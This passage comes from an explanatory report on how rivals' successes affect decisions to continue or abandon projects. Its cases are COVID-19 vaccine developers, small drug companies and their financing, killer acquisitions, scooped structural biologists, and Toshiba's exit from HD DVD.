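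The method works only if antibody levels predict protection, and researchers learned that they do from the leaders' trials. At the January 2021 workshop, Peter Dull of the Gates Foundation compared neutralizing antibody levels after vaccination with those in people who had recovered from COVID-19. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines produced more than three times the level found in recovered people and prevented about 95% of cases. AstraZeneca's produced about the same level as infection and had 62% efficacy at its standard dose. Sinovac's produced about a sixth of the level found after infection and had 50% efficacy. The comparisons were rough because each developer had used a different laboratory method, but efficacy rose with antibody levels, which was encouraging.

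Regulators came to accept this evidence during 2021. That April the French company Valneva began a trial of about 4,000 people in Britain, comparing the antibodies produced by its inactivated-virus vaccine with those produced by AstraZeneca's vaccine. In September regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore agreed that well-designed comparisons of this kind could support authorizing new COVID-19 vaccines. Valneva's trial was larger than Follmann's minimum, mainly because regulators also want safety data, but it was only about 4% of 103,000.

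Rivals' success first raised the cost of developing another vaccine, by making placebo trials difficult, then lowered it by providing a benchmark. A developer that quit in January 2021 to avoid a huge trial might have continued if it had known which rules would apply by the autumn. The cheaper route also has a commercial drawback, because showing only similar antibody levels gives doctors little reason to switch.

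### Why there was still something to win

The first two companies couldn't make enough vaccine for everyone. European governments were already in dispute over short supplies in January 2021, according to *Monitoring International Trends* (2021), a bulletin from Australia's National Blood Authority. While the shortage lasted, governments would buy almost any vaccine that worked, so later developers didn't have to take customers from Pfizer.

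Governments had also ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would succeed. In an advance purchase agreement, a government pays part of a developer's costs up front in return for the right to buy a set number of doses if regulators approve the vaccine. RAPS's *COVID-19 vaccine tracker* lists seven candidates that the United States funded through Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine program, including one from Novavax, one developed jointly by Sanofi and GSK, and both of Merck's. COVAX, an international program, pooled orders from many countries.

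Under the continuation rule, these contracts can lower a firm's remaining costs and raise its expected reward. The firm in the earlier example quit because it expected to gain 7.5 but still had to spend 10. If a government pays 4 of that 10, the firm continues. A guaranteed order also makes the remaining prize larger or at least more certain. But money that a company can keep even if it quits gives it no reason to continue. CureVac withdrew its vaccine after receiving €450 million from the European Union that it didn't have to return, according to *CureVac says 450 mln eur from EU is non-refundable*. Merck also quit despite American funding.

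Demand also varied by country. Okuyama found vaccine developers in 32 countries, including 55 in China and 53 in the United States. China never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use in its own population, which left that market to domestic companies. In other countries, domestic developers could lose this protection quickly, as Fakhravac's did when imports reached Iran.

New variants seemed to give trailing developers another chance, but the leaders could update their vaccines too, and mRNA made that fast. By January 2021 laboratory tests had shown that antibodies from people given Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine were about 6.5 to 8.6 times less effective against the variant first found in South Africa, later called Beta. CureVac, Imperial and Sanofi all hoped to sell boosters or vaccines against variants. By September 2022 Americans could get Pfizer and Moderna boosters that targeted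 the Omicron variant. Two months later the European Union approved Sanofi and GSK's vaccine, which targeted Beta even though that variant had largely disappeared.

### What became of those that carried on

Four of the best-known persisters did win approval.

| Vaccine | Approvals | Main evidence | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novavax (protein) | EU, December 2021; US emergency use, July 2022 | Placebo-controlled trials | Sales of about $1.6 billion in 2022, then a steep decline |
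| Medicago (virus-like particles grown in plants) | Canada, February 2022 | Placebo-controlled trial | Owner closed the company in 2023 without selling the vaccine commercially |
| Valneva (inactivated virus) | UK, April 2022; EU, June 2022 | Antibody comparison with AstraZeneca's vaccine | Sales of about €30 million in 2022; production stopped that year |
| Sanofi and GSK (protein) | EU, November 2022, as a booster | Antibody comparison with Pfizer's vaccine | Withdrawn in March 2024 for commercial reasons |

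Novavax started its trial barely in time to use a conventional placebo-controlled design. It began enrolling people in the United States and Mexico on 28 December 2020, ten days after Moderna's authorization, and recruited about 30,000 before most of them could get a vaccine elsewhere. To keep them in the trial, it later gave the vaccine to those who had received the placebo. In June 2021 it reported 90% efficacy. Manufacturing problems then delayed its applications for authorization, and by the time the FDA authorized the vaccine, most Americans who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine had already received one. Novavax's 2022 sales were about 4% of the $37.8 billion Pfizer reported for its vaccine.

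A dosing error delayed Sanofi and GSK's vaccine. BioPharma-Reporter's *COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) reports that they announced the delay on 11 December 2020 because older adults had responded poorly to the vaccine. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the companies would raise the dose and compare the new version with another vaccine. The vaccine was approved almost two years later. Two months after it was withdrawn, Sanofi, which had twice tried to make its own vaccine, agreed to pay Novavax $500 million upfront for rights that included selling Novavax's vaccine.

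Contracts helped these companies much less than the size of the orders suggested. Britain cancelled an order for 100 million doses from Valneva in September 2021, and the European Union cut its Valneva order from up to 60 million doses to 1.25 million. Canada had agreed to buy up to 76 million doses from Medicago. In 2024 Novavax agreed to pay up to $475 million to settle a dispute with Gavi over prepaid doses. The leaders had larger contracts. In May 2021 the European Union ordered up to 1.8 billion further doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, to arrive by 2023, which took up much of the demand that Valneva and Sanofi were still counting on.

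The later developers were not necessarily wrong to continue in early 2021. Vaccines were scarce, governments were paying much of the cost, and nobody knew whether the leaders' products would work against new variants. But a year's delay hurt developers far more here than in most drug markets. In Régnier and Ridley's formula, a second drug loses about four percentage points of market share for each year of delay. With COVID-19 vaccines, a government could go from buying any vaccine available to cancelling its orders within a year.

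### Demand and public funding since 2025

Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine sales fell from $37.8 billion in 2022 to about $5.4 billion in 2024. Moderna put its 2025 revenue at about $1.9 billion, a tenth of its 2022 revenue. In January 2026 it forecast growth of no more than 10% for the year. BioNTech agreed in June 2025 to buy CureVac, mostly for its mRNA technology and its work on cancer.

Public funding has also fallen. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, and in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. That same month, the FDA limited the season's updated COVID-19 vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk.

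Entering part of the American market after a rival has also become more expensive again. In May 2025 FDA officials said they would continue to accept antibody data for older and high-risk people, but would generally want randomized trials that measure actual disease before approving vaccines for healthy people under 65. Novavax won full approval that month for a similarly limited population. A newcomer that wants to sell to healthy younger adults would have to run the kind of large trial that followers avoided in 2021, with much lower potential sales.

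## Company finances and portfolios in decisions to stop

When Merck gave up its COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021, it had two treatments for the same disease that could use the freed staff and factories. A company with only one product has no other project to move them to. If it stops, it usually has to close, merge or start again with a new idea, so it may continue when a larger company facing the same odds would stop.

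A large company compares each project with its other projects. In the earlier example, the firm with a remaining prize of $300 million expected to gain $50 million by continuing, since it would spend another $100 million to earn an expected $150 million. It should still stop if it could use the same scientists to gain $80 million on another drug. The managers of a single-product company have no other project to switch to, and they lose their jobs if the company closes. The firm with a remaining prize of $220 million quit when its cost rose to $120 million, because it expected to earn only $110 million. If its managers were willing to lose up to $20 million of the shareholders' money to keep the company alive, they would accept the expected loss of $10 million and continue.

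### Small companies that kept weak drugs going

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, looked for this behavior in 235 cancer drugs that public companies took into Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with revenue of at most $30 million a year as early-stage and the rest as mature. In practice, the early-stage companies had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development. Cancer drugs suited the comparison because researchers judge most of them by the same measure, the share of patients whose tumors shrink. The table separates early-stage companies with less than $30 million in cash from those with more.

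| | Mature companies | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Phase III drugs as a share of all that entered Phase I | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Early-stage companies advanced more drugs into Phase II, where those drugs did worse. Tumors shrank in about 12% of patients in the mature companies' Phase II trials, 6% in the early-stage companies' trials, and 4% in the trials of early-stage companies with more cash. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of small companies won't drop their only drug as long as they can pay for the next trial. They acknowledge that the managers may instead be too optimistic, which would produce the same results.

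Bigger potential rewards don't seem to explain why the early-stage companies accepted worse odds. Their drugs were no more novel than the mature companies' drugs, and the seven that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year against $204 million for the mature companies' drugs. Partners didn't restrain them either. Nearly two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs were developed in an alliance, usually with a large drug company, and these advanced to Phase II at about the same rate as those without one.

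The table's last row suggests that reluctance to stop isn't the only difference between early-stage and mature companies. If both had started with equally good drugs and the early-stage ones had only been slower to give up, the same share of drugs would eventually have reached Phase III. The early-stage companies with little cash came close to the mature companies, but those with more cash fell far short. Since having cash can't make a drug worse, these companies may have had weaker drugs from the beginning, or just bad luck, as their percentage is based on a single drug that reached Phase III. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that accounts for how long each drug had been in development, the two groups of early-stage companies were about equally slow to reach Phase III. The evidence that companies with cash push more drugs into Phase II is stronger than the evidence about what happened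 afterwards.

Guedj and Scharfstein didn't examine how companies respond to news about rivals. But if their explanation is right, a single-product company should be slower than a large one to quit after any discouraging news, whether a close rival has failed or a competitor has taken the market. Krieger's termination figures support this only weakly, since experienced companies ended just slightly more of their Phase II projects than smaller ones did.

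### What extra money changes

Companies prepare for the possibility that investors may refuse to fund the next trial. Thakor and Lo (2020), in *Competition and R&D Financing*, studied the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which made it much easier for generic copies to compete with patented drugs in the United States. They compared drug companies with similar research-intensive companies in other industries, before and after the law. After the law, drug companies put more into research relative to their existing products, held more cash and had less debt net of cash. The pattern was stronger among drug companies with many drugs in crowded classes. Drug companies ended up with fewer patents, but the stock market valued each one more highly, which Thakor and Lo interpret as a sign that the companies had concentrated on fewer, better projects.

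The competition in this case came from copies of old drugs rather than a rival's new one, so it provides little direct evidence about when companies quit. But Thakor and Lo's model explains why a company would want the cash. In the model, research has two stages, and if the first gives only a modest result, outside investors won't finance the second. Insiders still want to continue, partly for benefits, such as knowledge, that outside investors can't share. A company with enough cash can go ahead without outside funding. It can therefore continue a good drug that investors have misjudged, or a bad one that its managers are unwilling to drop.

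Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, give the more favorable view of extra money. They measured each new drug candidate's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of all earlier candidates. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their substructures with an earlier one, as Merck's Zocor did with Merck's Mevacor. A candidate one standard deviation more novel than another for the same disease was 24% less likely to win approval, but its patents were estimated to be worth about 10% more on average, after allowing for the higher risk of failure.

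In these data, novel candidates made up 56% of large companies' pipelines and 47% of small companies', although large companies are often accused of avoiding new ideas. Krieger and colleagues argue that even large companies develop too few novel candidates, because a run of failures could force them to raise money on bad terms.

Krieger and colleagues studied a windfall from Medicare Part D, a US program that made drugs for the elderly more profitable by extending prescription coverage for older people. Companies gained most if those drugs still had long patent protection. To separate the effect of having more money from the effect of seeing a bigger market for new drugs, the researchers compared companies that sold the same share of their drugs to the elderly and had the same protection left overall, but differed in which drugs the protection covered.

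Companies that gained more from the program developed more new drugs, and nearly all of the increase was in novel ones. A 10% rise in a company's research spending was associated with about 10% to 16% more novel drug candidates and at most 3% more close copies. The new drugs included some for children, so the companies weren't only responding to demand from the newly insured elderly. The increase came from public companies that had held little cash before the program, while those with plenty of cash didn't change.

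This result is consistent with Guedj and Scharfstein because the companies are different. A company needs drugs on the market to receive a windfall from Medicare, and one with several projects can spend the money on whichever looks best, while an early-stage company with one drug can spend its money only on that drug. The result also suggests that a company short of money will be more inclined to follow a rival's proven approach than to move to something new, though nobody has tested this directly.

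### A rival's success and the share price

A small company that pays for its trials by selling shares depends on how investors interpret a rival's news. Suppose the firm with a remaining prize of $300 million has no cash and needs $100 million to continue. Its managers think the drug has a one-half chance of success, so they expect $150 million and want to go ahead. If investors agree, they will supply the money in return for two-thirds of the company. If investors put the chance at 30%, they expect only $90 million and won't pay $100 million even for the whole company, so the project ends. A large company whose managers held the same beliefs about the same drug would continue, using its own cash.

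In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh studied how rivals are affected when the FDA names a drug a "breakthrough therapy". This status was introduced in July 2012 for drugs whose early results show a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Shares in the company that received the designation rose, and shares in companies developing drugs for the same disease fell. On average, investors evidently expected the rivals' lost sales to outweigh any encouraging evidence that the science worked.

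Garfinkel and Hammoudeh followed drugs that were in Phase II when a competitor received the designation and compared their progress to Phase III with that of unaffected projects. Drugs for less crowded diseases became more likely to advance, and drugs for crowded ones less likely. But drugs that shared at least one target and action with the designated drug became more likely to advance whether or not the disease was crowded. The increase was largest where few others were competing and the disease made up a large part of the company's portfolio.

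This is some of the best evidence that learning from a rival's success can outweigh discouragement, because it separates technologies in a way that Rao's study of approvals doesn't. Rivals hadn't been advancing faster before the designation, so a general improvement in the field probably doesn't explain the result. But a breakthrough designation usually comes before approval, when most of the market is still open, much like the intermediate success in Choi's model. The result may therefore not hold once the winning drug is on sale. Reaching Phase III more often also isn't the same as quitting less often, since many Phase II projects neither advance nor are abandoned.

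Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found almost no change in companies' total research spending or patents. They think companies were moving resources between projects in their portfolios. But rivals with no approved drug for the disease made fewer acquisitions and built up cash, while those already selling one made more acquisitions, spent cash and borrowed more.

Other studies of share prices also find both gains and losses for rivals. Austin's *Patents, Spillovers and Competition in Biotechnology* examined more than 600 patents, most of them awarded to 20 leading biotechnology companies. A patent on a core technology in a contested field was worth $13 million to $21 million in total and added $3 million to $6 million to the value of each rival, presumably because rivals could learn from it. Some high-profile patents lowered rivals' values, but most patents had no clear effect. Liu's undergraduate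 thesis, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2026), examined early trial results announced between 2022 and 2024. It found that over five days, competitors in the same disease lost value, while companies with overlapping technology gained value.

Share prices can reflect changes in a project's value that don't show up in counts of terminations, but mainly at small companies, since a single drug barely affects the value of a large one. In Hwang (2013), *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds*, large companies' share prices fell by a median of only 1.7% even when one of their own trials went badly. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, which analyzed 13,807 trials, found that the size of the reaction depended more on whether the sponsor was an early biotechnology company or a big pharmaceutical one than on anything about the trial.

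### Stopping for lack of money

A fall in share prices can end a project even when nobody has learned anything new about the drug. In *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, Mace (2023) studied 576 drugs whose publicly traded developers announced a Phase I trial between 2008 and 2015. Drugs were 11 percentage points less likely to reach Phase II if the American stock market fell in the 60 days after the announcement. Whether the market falls in that period is close to random from the company's point of view.

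The chance of continuing fell by 11 percentage points, or about 15%, not the 40% Mace reports. About 27% of the drugs stopped at Phase I, so 11 points is 40% of the average chance of *stopping*.

The drugs that survived a downturn were no more likely to succeed later, so companies weren't using the bad market to drop their worst projects. Market falls had no consistent effect on drugs in Phase II or III, and no effect on private companies, which don't raise money by selling shares on the stock market. The effect was strongest among companies whose own shares did badly or that failed to find a partner. However, when Mace combined each company's drugs by year, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

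Some companies have publicly cited a lack of money when stopping a project. In 2009 Marshall Edwards cut short a trial of its ovarian cancer drug phenoxodiol and said that raising the money to finish was "most unlikely". In 2003 MediGene suspended work on a brain tumor drug to save cash but kept working on a related drug for liver tumors.

A rival's success could work in the same way by lowering one company's share price instead of the whole market. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh show that rivals' shares fall, and Mace shows that small early projects are vulnerable when money is hard to raise. But neither tracked whether a company failed to raise money after a rival's success and then ended a project. If this happens, the stop would look like discouragement in the data, even though the company's managers might still believe in the drug.

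### Projects that a competitor buys and closes

A project can also end because a competitor buys it. In the early 2000s, Questcor had a US monopoly on Acthar, a hormone drug that treats infantile spasms and other serious conditions. Development of a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, for the US market began later that decade. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen in 2013 and didn't develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

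*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) explains why such a purchase can be profitable. Suppose a startup's drug has an even chance of success, needs another $100 million to finish its trials, and would earn $300 million if it succeeded. The startup expects to earn $150 million, more than the remaining cost, so it continues. An established company earns $500 million from a similar drug, but would earn only $250 million if the startup succeeded. If it owned both drugs, it would earn $600 million, which is $100 million more than it earns now. At even odds, that gain is worth $50 million, half the cost of finishing the trials, so the established company would end the project if it owned it. It also has good reason to buy the startup, which is worth $50 million on its own, because leaving it alone would reduce the established company's expected earnings by $125 million.

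To see how often companies buy competing drug projects to end them, Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies, including after a project changed owners. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on the market or in development, in the same therapeutic class with the same mechanism. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects bought by companies without an overlapping drug. The two groups had looked similar before the purchase. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately and permanently. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a competing project.

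Buyers don't seem to have stopped overlapping projects because they wanted only the startup's scientists or technology, or because they were keeping the best of several drugs. Only 22% of the startups' inventors later worked for the buyer, the buyers' new drugs didn't resemble the ones they had closed, and the pattern held for startups with a single drug. A buyer whose own drug used the same mechanism might have known better than the startup that the project was likely to fail, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was concentrated where the buyer had most to lose, with few competitors and many years left on its own patent. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the competition authorities.

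These endings are easy to mistake for discouragement by a rival's success. A researcher looking only at Synacthen's record would see a drug whose development stopped while a rival using the same technology was already selling in the same market. The rival's success gave Synacthen's new owner, Questcor, a reason to stop the project because Questcor sold the rival drug, but an independent owner could still have gained from finishing it. Counting such cases as reactions to a rival's success would overstate how often that success makes a project not worth finishing.

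Ownership records and the amount of competition can each distinguish most projects stopped because a rival succeeded from those a buyer acquired to close. In Rao's data, companies in Phase III quit mainly when three or four competitors had approved drugs, whereas buyers close overlapping projects mainly where there is little competition. The time between purchase and closure also helps. Merck and Johnson & Johnson worked on the hepatitis C drugs they had bought in 2014 for about three more years before abandoning them, so those purchases don't look like attempts to remove a competitor. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found similar results when they excluded projects that a buyer might have acquired to close.

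## Scientists who lose a priority race

Academic scientists also have to decide whether to continue after a rival succeeds, but they stand to lose credit more than sales. The first scientist to publish a discovery gets *priority*, meaning recognition as its discoverer, which helps them win jobs, grants and prizes. Scientists who lose such a race say they were scooped. Economists have often assumed that the loser gets nothing, as Fudenberg and colleagues did for patent races. If so, almost any unfinished project would be worth dropping once a rival had published.

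Researchers can rarely check whether scooped scientists abandon their projects, because a dropped project usually never appears in print. In many fields, two papers on the same question also differ enough that neither makes the other redundant. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception.

### How the races come to light

To find a protein's structure, a team usually grows the protein into crystals by slow trial and error. It then fires X-rays at the crystals and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. There is one right answer, so a second paper on the same protein mostly confirms the first. Journals require the team to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper does.

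Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used dates in the Protein Data Bank to find races, in which separate teams deposited structures of the same protein, or a closely related one, before any of them could see another's. They counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner. Excluding near-ties, they found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, about 5% of the total.

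In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden, in March 2013, and published in *Science* while Leiden's paper was still under review. Leiden later published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

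Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of losing only if luck mostly decides who wins. Winners came from top-50 universities somewhat more often (28% against 22%) and had records that predicted about 6% more citations. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

### What second place is worth

Hill and Stein's main analysis covers losers who had already deposited their structure when the winner's became public. They also studied losers who had collected their X-ray data but hadn't yet deposited a structure.

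| Losers compared with winners | Loser had deposited | Loser had data but hadn't deposited |
|---|---|---|
| Published a paper | 2.6 points below 88% | 2.0 points below 84% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 6.2 points below 32% | 8.7 points below 28% |
| Citations within five years | 21% fewer | 28% fewer |

The citation figures are coefficients on a nearly logarithmic scale, read directly as percentages. Converted properly, they are about 19% and 25%.

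A loser who had deposited received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, or nearly four-fifths of what the winner got, while the second drug in the earlier example kept two-thirds of what it would have earned by coming first. The share of projects that went unpublished rose from about 12% to 15%, or roughly 43 extra projects among 1,668 losers. Hill and Stein describe this as abandonment, though journals may have rejected some of the papers. Most teams had good reason to finish, since little remained to pay for by this stage.

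The journal a paper appears in accounts for most of the citation penalty. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser's received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* sometimes published scooped papers, but 90% of those were already under review when the winner's structure came out. Losers whose structures came out within about a month of the winner's were cited as often as the winner, while those about eight months behind were cited roughly half as often. Some of the slower teams may have had weaker projects to begin with.

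The losing team's share of citations also depends on how well known each laboratory is. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65% of the two papers' citations, but a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A prominent team that loses therefore has little reason to quit, while an obscure team has more.

### Projects that left no record

The archive can't show how many teams drop a project before depositing a structure. In another race, described in Hill and Stein's slides on *Scooped!*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) deposited an immune-receptor structure on 27 June 2005, one day before the Scripps Research Institute's became public. The paper's main analysis would have excluded the NIH team if it had deposited two days later, and there would have been no deposit if the team had read the Scripps paper and given up.

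Hill and Stein's second group of losers only partly solves this problem. It includes teams that hadn't finished when they lost, but only if they later deposited a structure. Suppose 100 teams have their data when a rival publishes. Sixty give up, 40 deposit, and 33 of those publish. The publication rate among losers in the archive would be about 82%, the rate Hill and Stein found, even though only 33 of the 100 teams published. A team still trying to grow crystals when the rival published wouldn't appear in either group.

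The teams that persisted changed their plans. On average their structures became public 2.1 years after the winner's, compared with about four months for losers who had already deposited. Part of that gap is expected, because the archive releases deposited structures after a year and the teams that persisted by definition finished later. But their papers were also broader. They were 6 percentage points more likely to include several structures and 4 points more likely to have a word such as "function" or "mechanism" in the title. They were also 8 points more likely to use molecular replacement, which uses a known structure as a starting point for solving a similar one. The winner's success had made the remaining work cheaper, whereas Roche's success with its SMA drug seems to have made Novartis's work more expensive.

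In an online appendix, Hill and Stein (2024) model the choice between finishing a project quickly and doing more work on it. A project's value grows with the time *m* spent on it as ln(1 + *m*), so each additional unit of time adds less value. Each unit also reduces the scientist's payoff by 0.5. A scientist with no news of a rival stops at *m* = 1, because working longer would add less than 0.5 per unit of time.

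Suppose a rival publishes just as she is starting, and she loses about 10% of the credit for each unit of time she then takes. She stops earlier, at about 0.7. If the rival's paper also halves her costs, she continues to about 1.6. Her gain after costs is then 0.41, more than the 0.19 she would have gained if nobody had scooped her, so the assumption that her costs halve is probably too generous. In the model's third case, no amount of further work is worth the cost and she abandons the project, a choice the archive does not record.

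### Whether losers leave the field

A scientist can finish a scooped project and still change direction afterwards. Hill and Stein tracked what winners and losers published over the next five years, excluding papers from the race itself. About 70% of winners published another structure in that time, and losers were 4.2 percentage points less likely to do so.

Losing had a larger effect on people early in their careers. Among those who had first published no more than seven years earlier, 47% of winners published something else in the life and medical sciences, compared with about 41% of losers. Nearly all the experienced scientists kept publishing whether they had won or lost, but the losers were 4 percentage points less likely to publish another structure.

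Some of these scientists may have become discouraged and changed topics. Others may have wanted to stay but failed to get a job or grant because their best paper had appeared in a lesser journal. The data can't distinguish between the two groups.

Overall, losers didn't publish detectably fewer papers, but their later work received about 20% fewer citations. Hill and Stein could follow a smaller set of older races for ten years, and by then most of the citation gap had disappeared. Losers were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have published another structure, and early-career losers were 5.6 points less likely.

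### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019 Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists and got 822 responses. They asked the biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project, and to say what would happen if a rival published the same result in *Science*.

| | Scientists' average answer | All races in the archive | Races most like the question |
|---|---|---|---|
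| Chance of getting scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after getting scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists were too pessimistic on every measure. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* (2025). Less prominent scientists were more pessimistic about publishing and citations. Their pessimism is partly justified, since well-known laboratories attract more citations.

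The gap in the first row may be smaller than it looks. Only 9% of those contacted replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Respondents may also have had in mind any rival paper that made their main point first, while Hill and Stein count only structures of closely related proteins. Small risks also add up over a career. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein 2025) cites a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists had lost at least one race. At 3% per project, a scientist would have about that chance of losing at least one race after 35 projects.

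Scientists could still quit when they shouldn't if they overestimate how many citations they would lose by being scooped. Suppose a scientist cares only about citations, and finishing her project is worth the effort only if it brings her at least 60. If the winner gets 100 and she expects 41, she drops the project. But a scientist who loses typically gets about 79, or 72 if scooped before depositing, so she should have finished.

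Fear of losing the race could also keep a scientist from starting a project. A 27% chance of losing 59% of the project's citations lowers its expected citations by 16%, while a 3% chance of losing 21% lowers them by less than 1%.

Hill and Stein's data don't show scientists needlessly abandoning projects after losing a race, but most such cases wouldn't appear in the data. Only 6% of survey respondents said they would abandon the hypothetical project they were asked about, and that project was already complete. Scientists with a year of work left might answer differently, and nobody can observe the projects that scientists avoid for fear of a rival.

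### Rushing to avoid losing

Fear of losing can also make scientists work faster. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who choose how long to work on a project without knowing how far their rivals have got. More time improves the work but increases the risk of coming second. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most.

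To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance from features that scientists could see in advance, such as its type, the organism it came from and how many earlier papers mentioned it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with those at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than the less important ones, about 6% of which were in one. Teams finished the more important proteins over two months sooner, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that includes the precision of the X-ray data.

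The evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for a difference in speed. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, about three-quarters of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve, but adjusting for the molecules' size made little difference to Hill and Stein's results. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide range of proteins and who published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Importance was less strongly linked to poor quality in these groups, as one would expect if competition for credit were causing the rush. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer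 quality checks.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment to do it. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

This evidence concerns the threat of a rival, not news that one has succeeded. But it shows that an important problem can attract scientists even when they expect competition, much as rivals' human trials attracted drug companies in Markou and colleagues' study.

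### Journals that take the second paper

Some journals have tried to increase the rewards for publishing second. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has had a formal policy of considering papers that "confirm or extend a recently published study". In the races Hill and Stein studied, the losers' structures were on average about as precise as the winners', so a second paper can be a useful independent check.

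Other journals make it harder to continue a scooped project. *Science* asks its reviewers whether a paper's conclusions are too similar to published work. One publisher would share its editorial dates with Hill and Stein only if it wasn't named, because it didn't want to give public evidence that it published scooped papers.

Preprints, papers posted online before a journal accepts them, could let a team claim priority sooner. But 80% of the surveyed biologists rarely or never circulated their findings this way. Posting early also shows rivals the result, which they can easily copy in this field.

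Hill and Stein didn't measure whether policies that protect scooped teams keep them from giving up. A proposed grace period of a few months, during which journals would still consider a scooped paper, would mainly help teams that had nearly finished, and most of those teams publish anyway. Teams that lost before depositing their structures took about two years to release them, so most would miss the deadline unless they cut short the extra experiments that made their papers different from the winner's.

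## Standards wars and the disk-drive race

Scientists who lose a race to publish still get most of the citations that the winner gets, but a company that loses a fight over a technical standard may keep almost nothing, because customers want whatever other customers have. In February 2008 Toshiba abandoned HD DVD, its high-definition successor to the DVD, less than seven weeks after one film studio sided with Sony's rival format, Blu-ray. Among makers of hard disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, the companies just behind the leader tended to catch up, and followers innovated more than leaders did.

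### How a market tips

A product has a network effect if each buyer values it more when more people buy the same product or a compatible one. Telephones have a direct network effect because each new owner is another person to call. With disc players the effect is indirect, since studios release more films in a format that more people can play, and people buy the player that has more films. If two incompatible formats compete, a small lead can therefore grow by itself. The market has tipped once buyers and studios choose one format because they expect it to win.

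On 4 January 2008 Warner Bros., which had been releasing its films on both Blu-ray and HD DVD, announced that it would drop HD DVD. The decision added no films to Blu-ray, but anyone who bought an HD DVD player would now miss Warner's new releases. In mid-February Netflix, Best Buy and Wal-Mart also chose Blu-ray. On 19 February Toshiba said that it would stop developing, making and selling HD DVD players and recorders. Residential Systems reported that Toshiba aimed to close the business by the end of March.

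In its press release, Toshiba attributed its decision to drop HD DVD to "recent major changes in the market". Its president, Atsutoshi Nishida, cited Warner's decision when speaking to reporters, according to Stereophile's *Blu-ray the Winner*. But in the announcement for American customers, Toshiba (2008) still called HD DVD the best format for consumers. Both formats had been on sale since 2006 and everyone knew they worked, so Blu-ray's success had only the discouragement effect.

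Toshiba's HD DVD business lost 60.2 billion yen in the year to March 2008, and closing it cost about 48 billion more, mostly for shutting assembly lines and dealing with unsold stock, according to *Toshiba's Profit Falls 95 Percent on HD DVD Losses*. The total was a little over $1 billion. HEXUS gives an estimate of 730,000 units sold worldwide, so the final year's losses alone came to roughly $1,400 per unit sold.

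The continuation rule leaves out the cost of stopping, which was large for Toshiba. Stopping was still cheaper than continuing, because another year like the last one would have cost the company 60 billion yen, and it would probably have had to pay the closing costs afterwards anyway. Continuing made sense only if Toshiba had a realistic chance of winning the studios back. A Toshiba executive told reporters that April that leaving HD DVD would help the next year's results, according to DV Hardware's *Toshiba fourth quarter profit down 95 percent* (2008).

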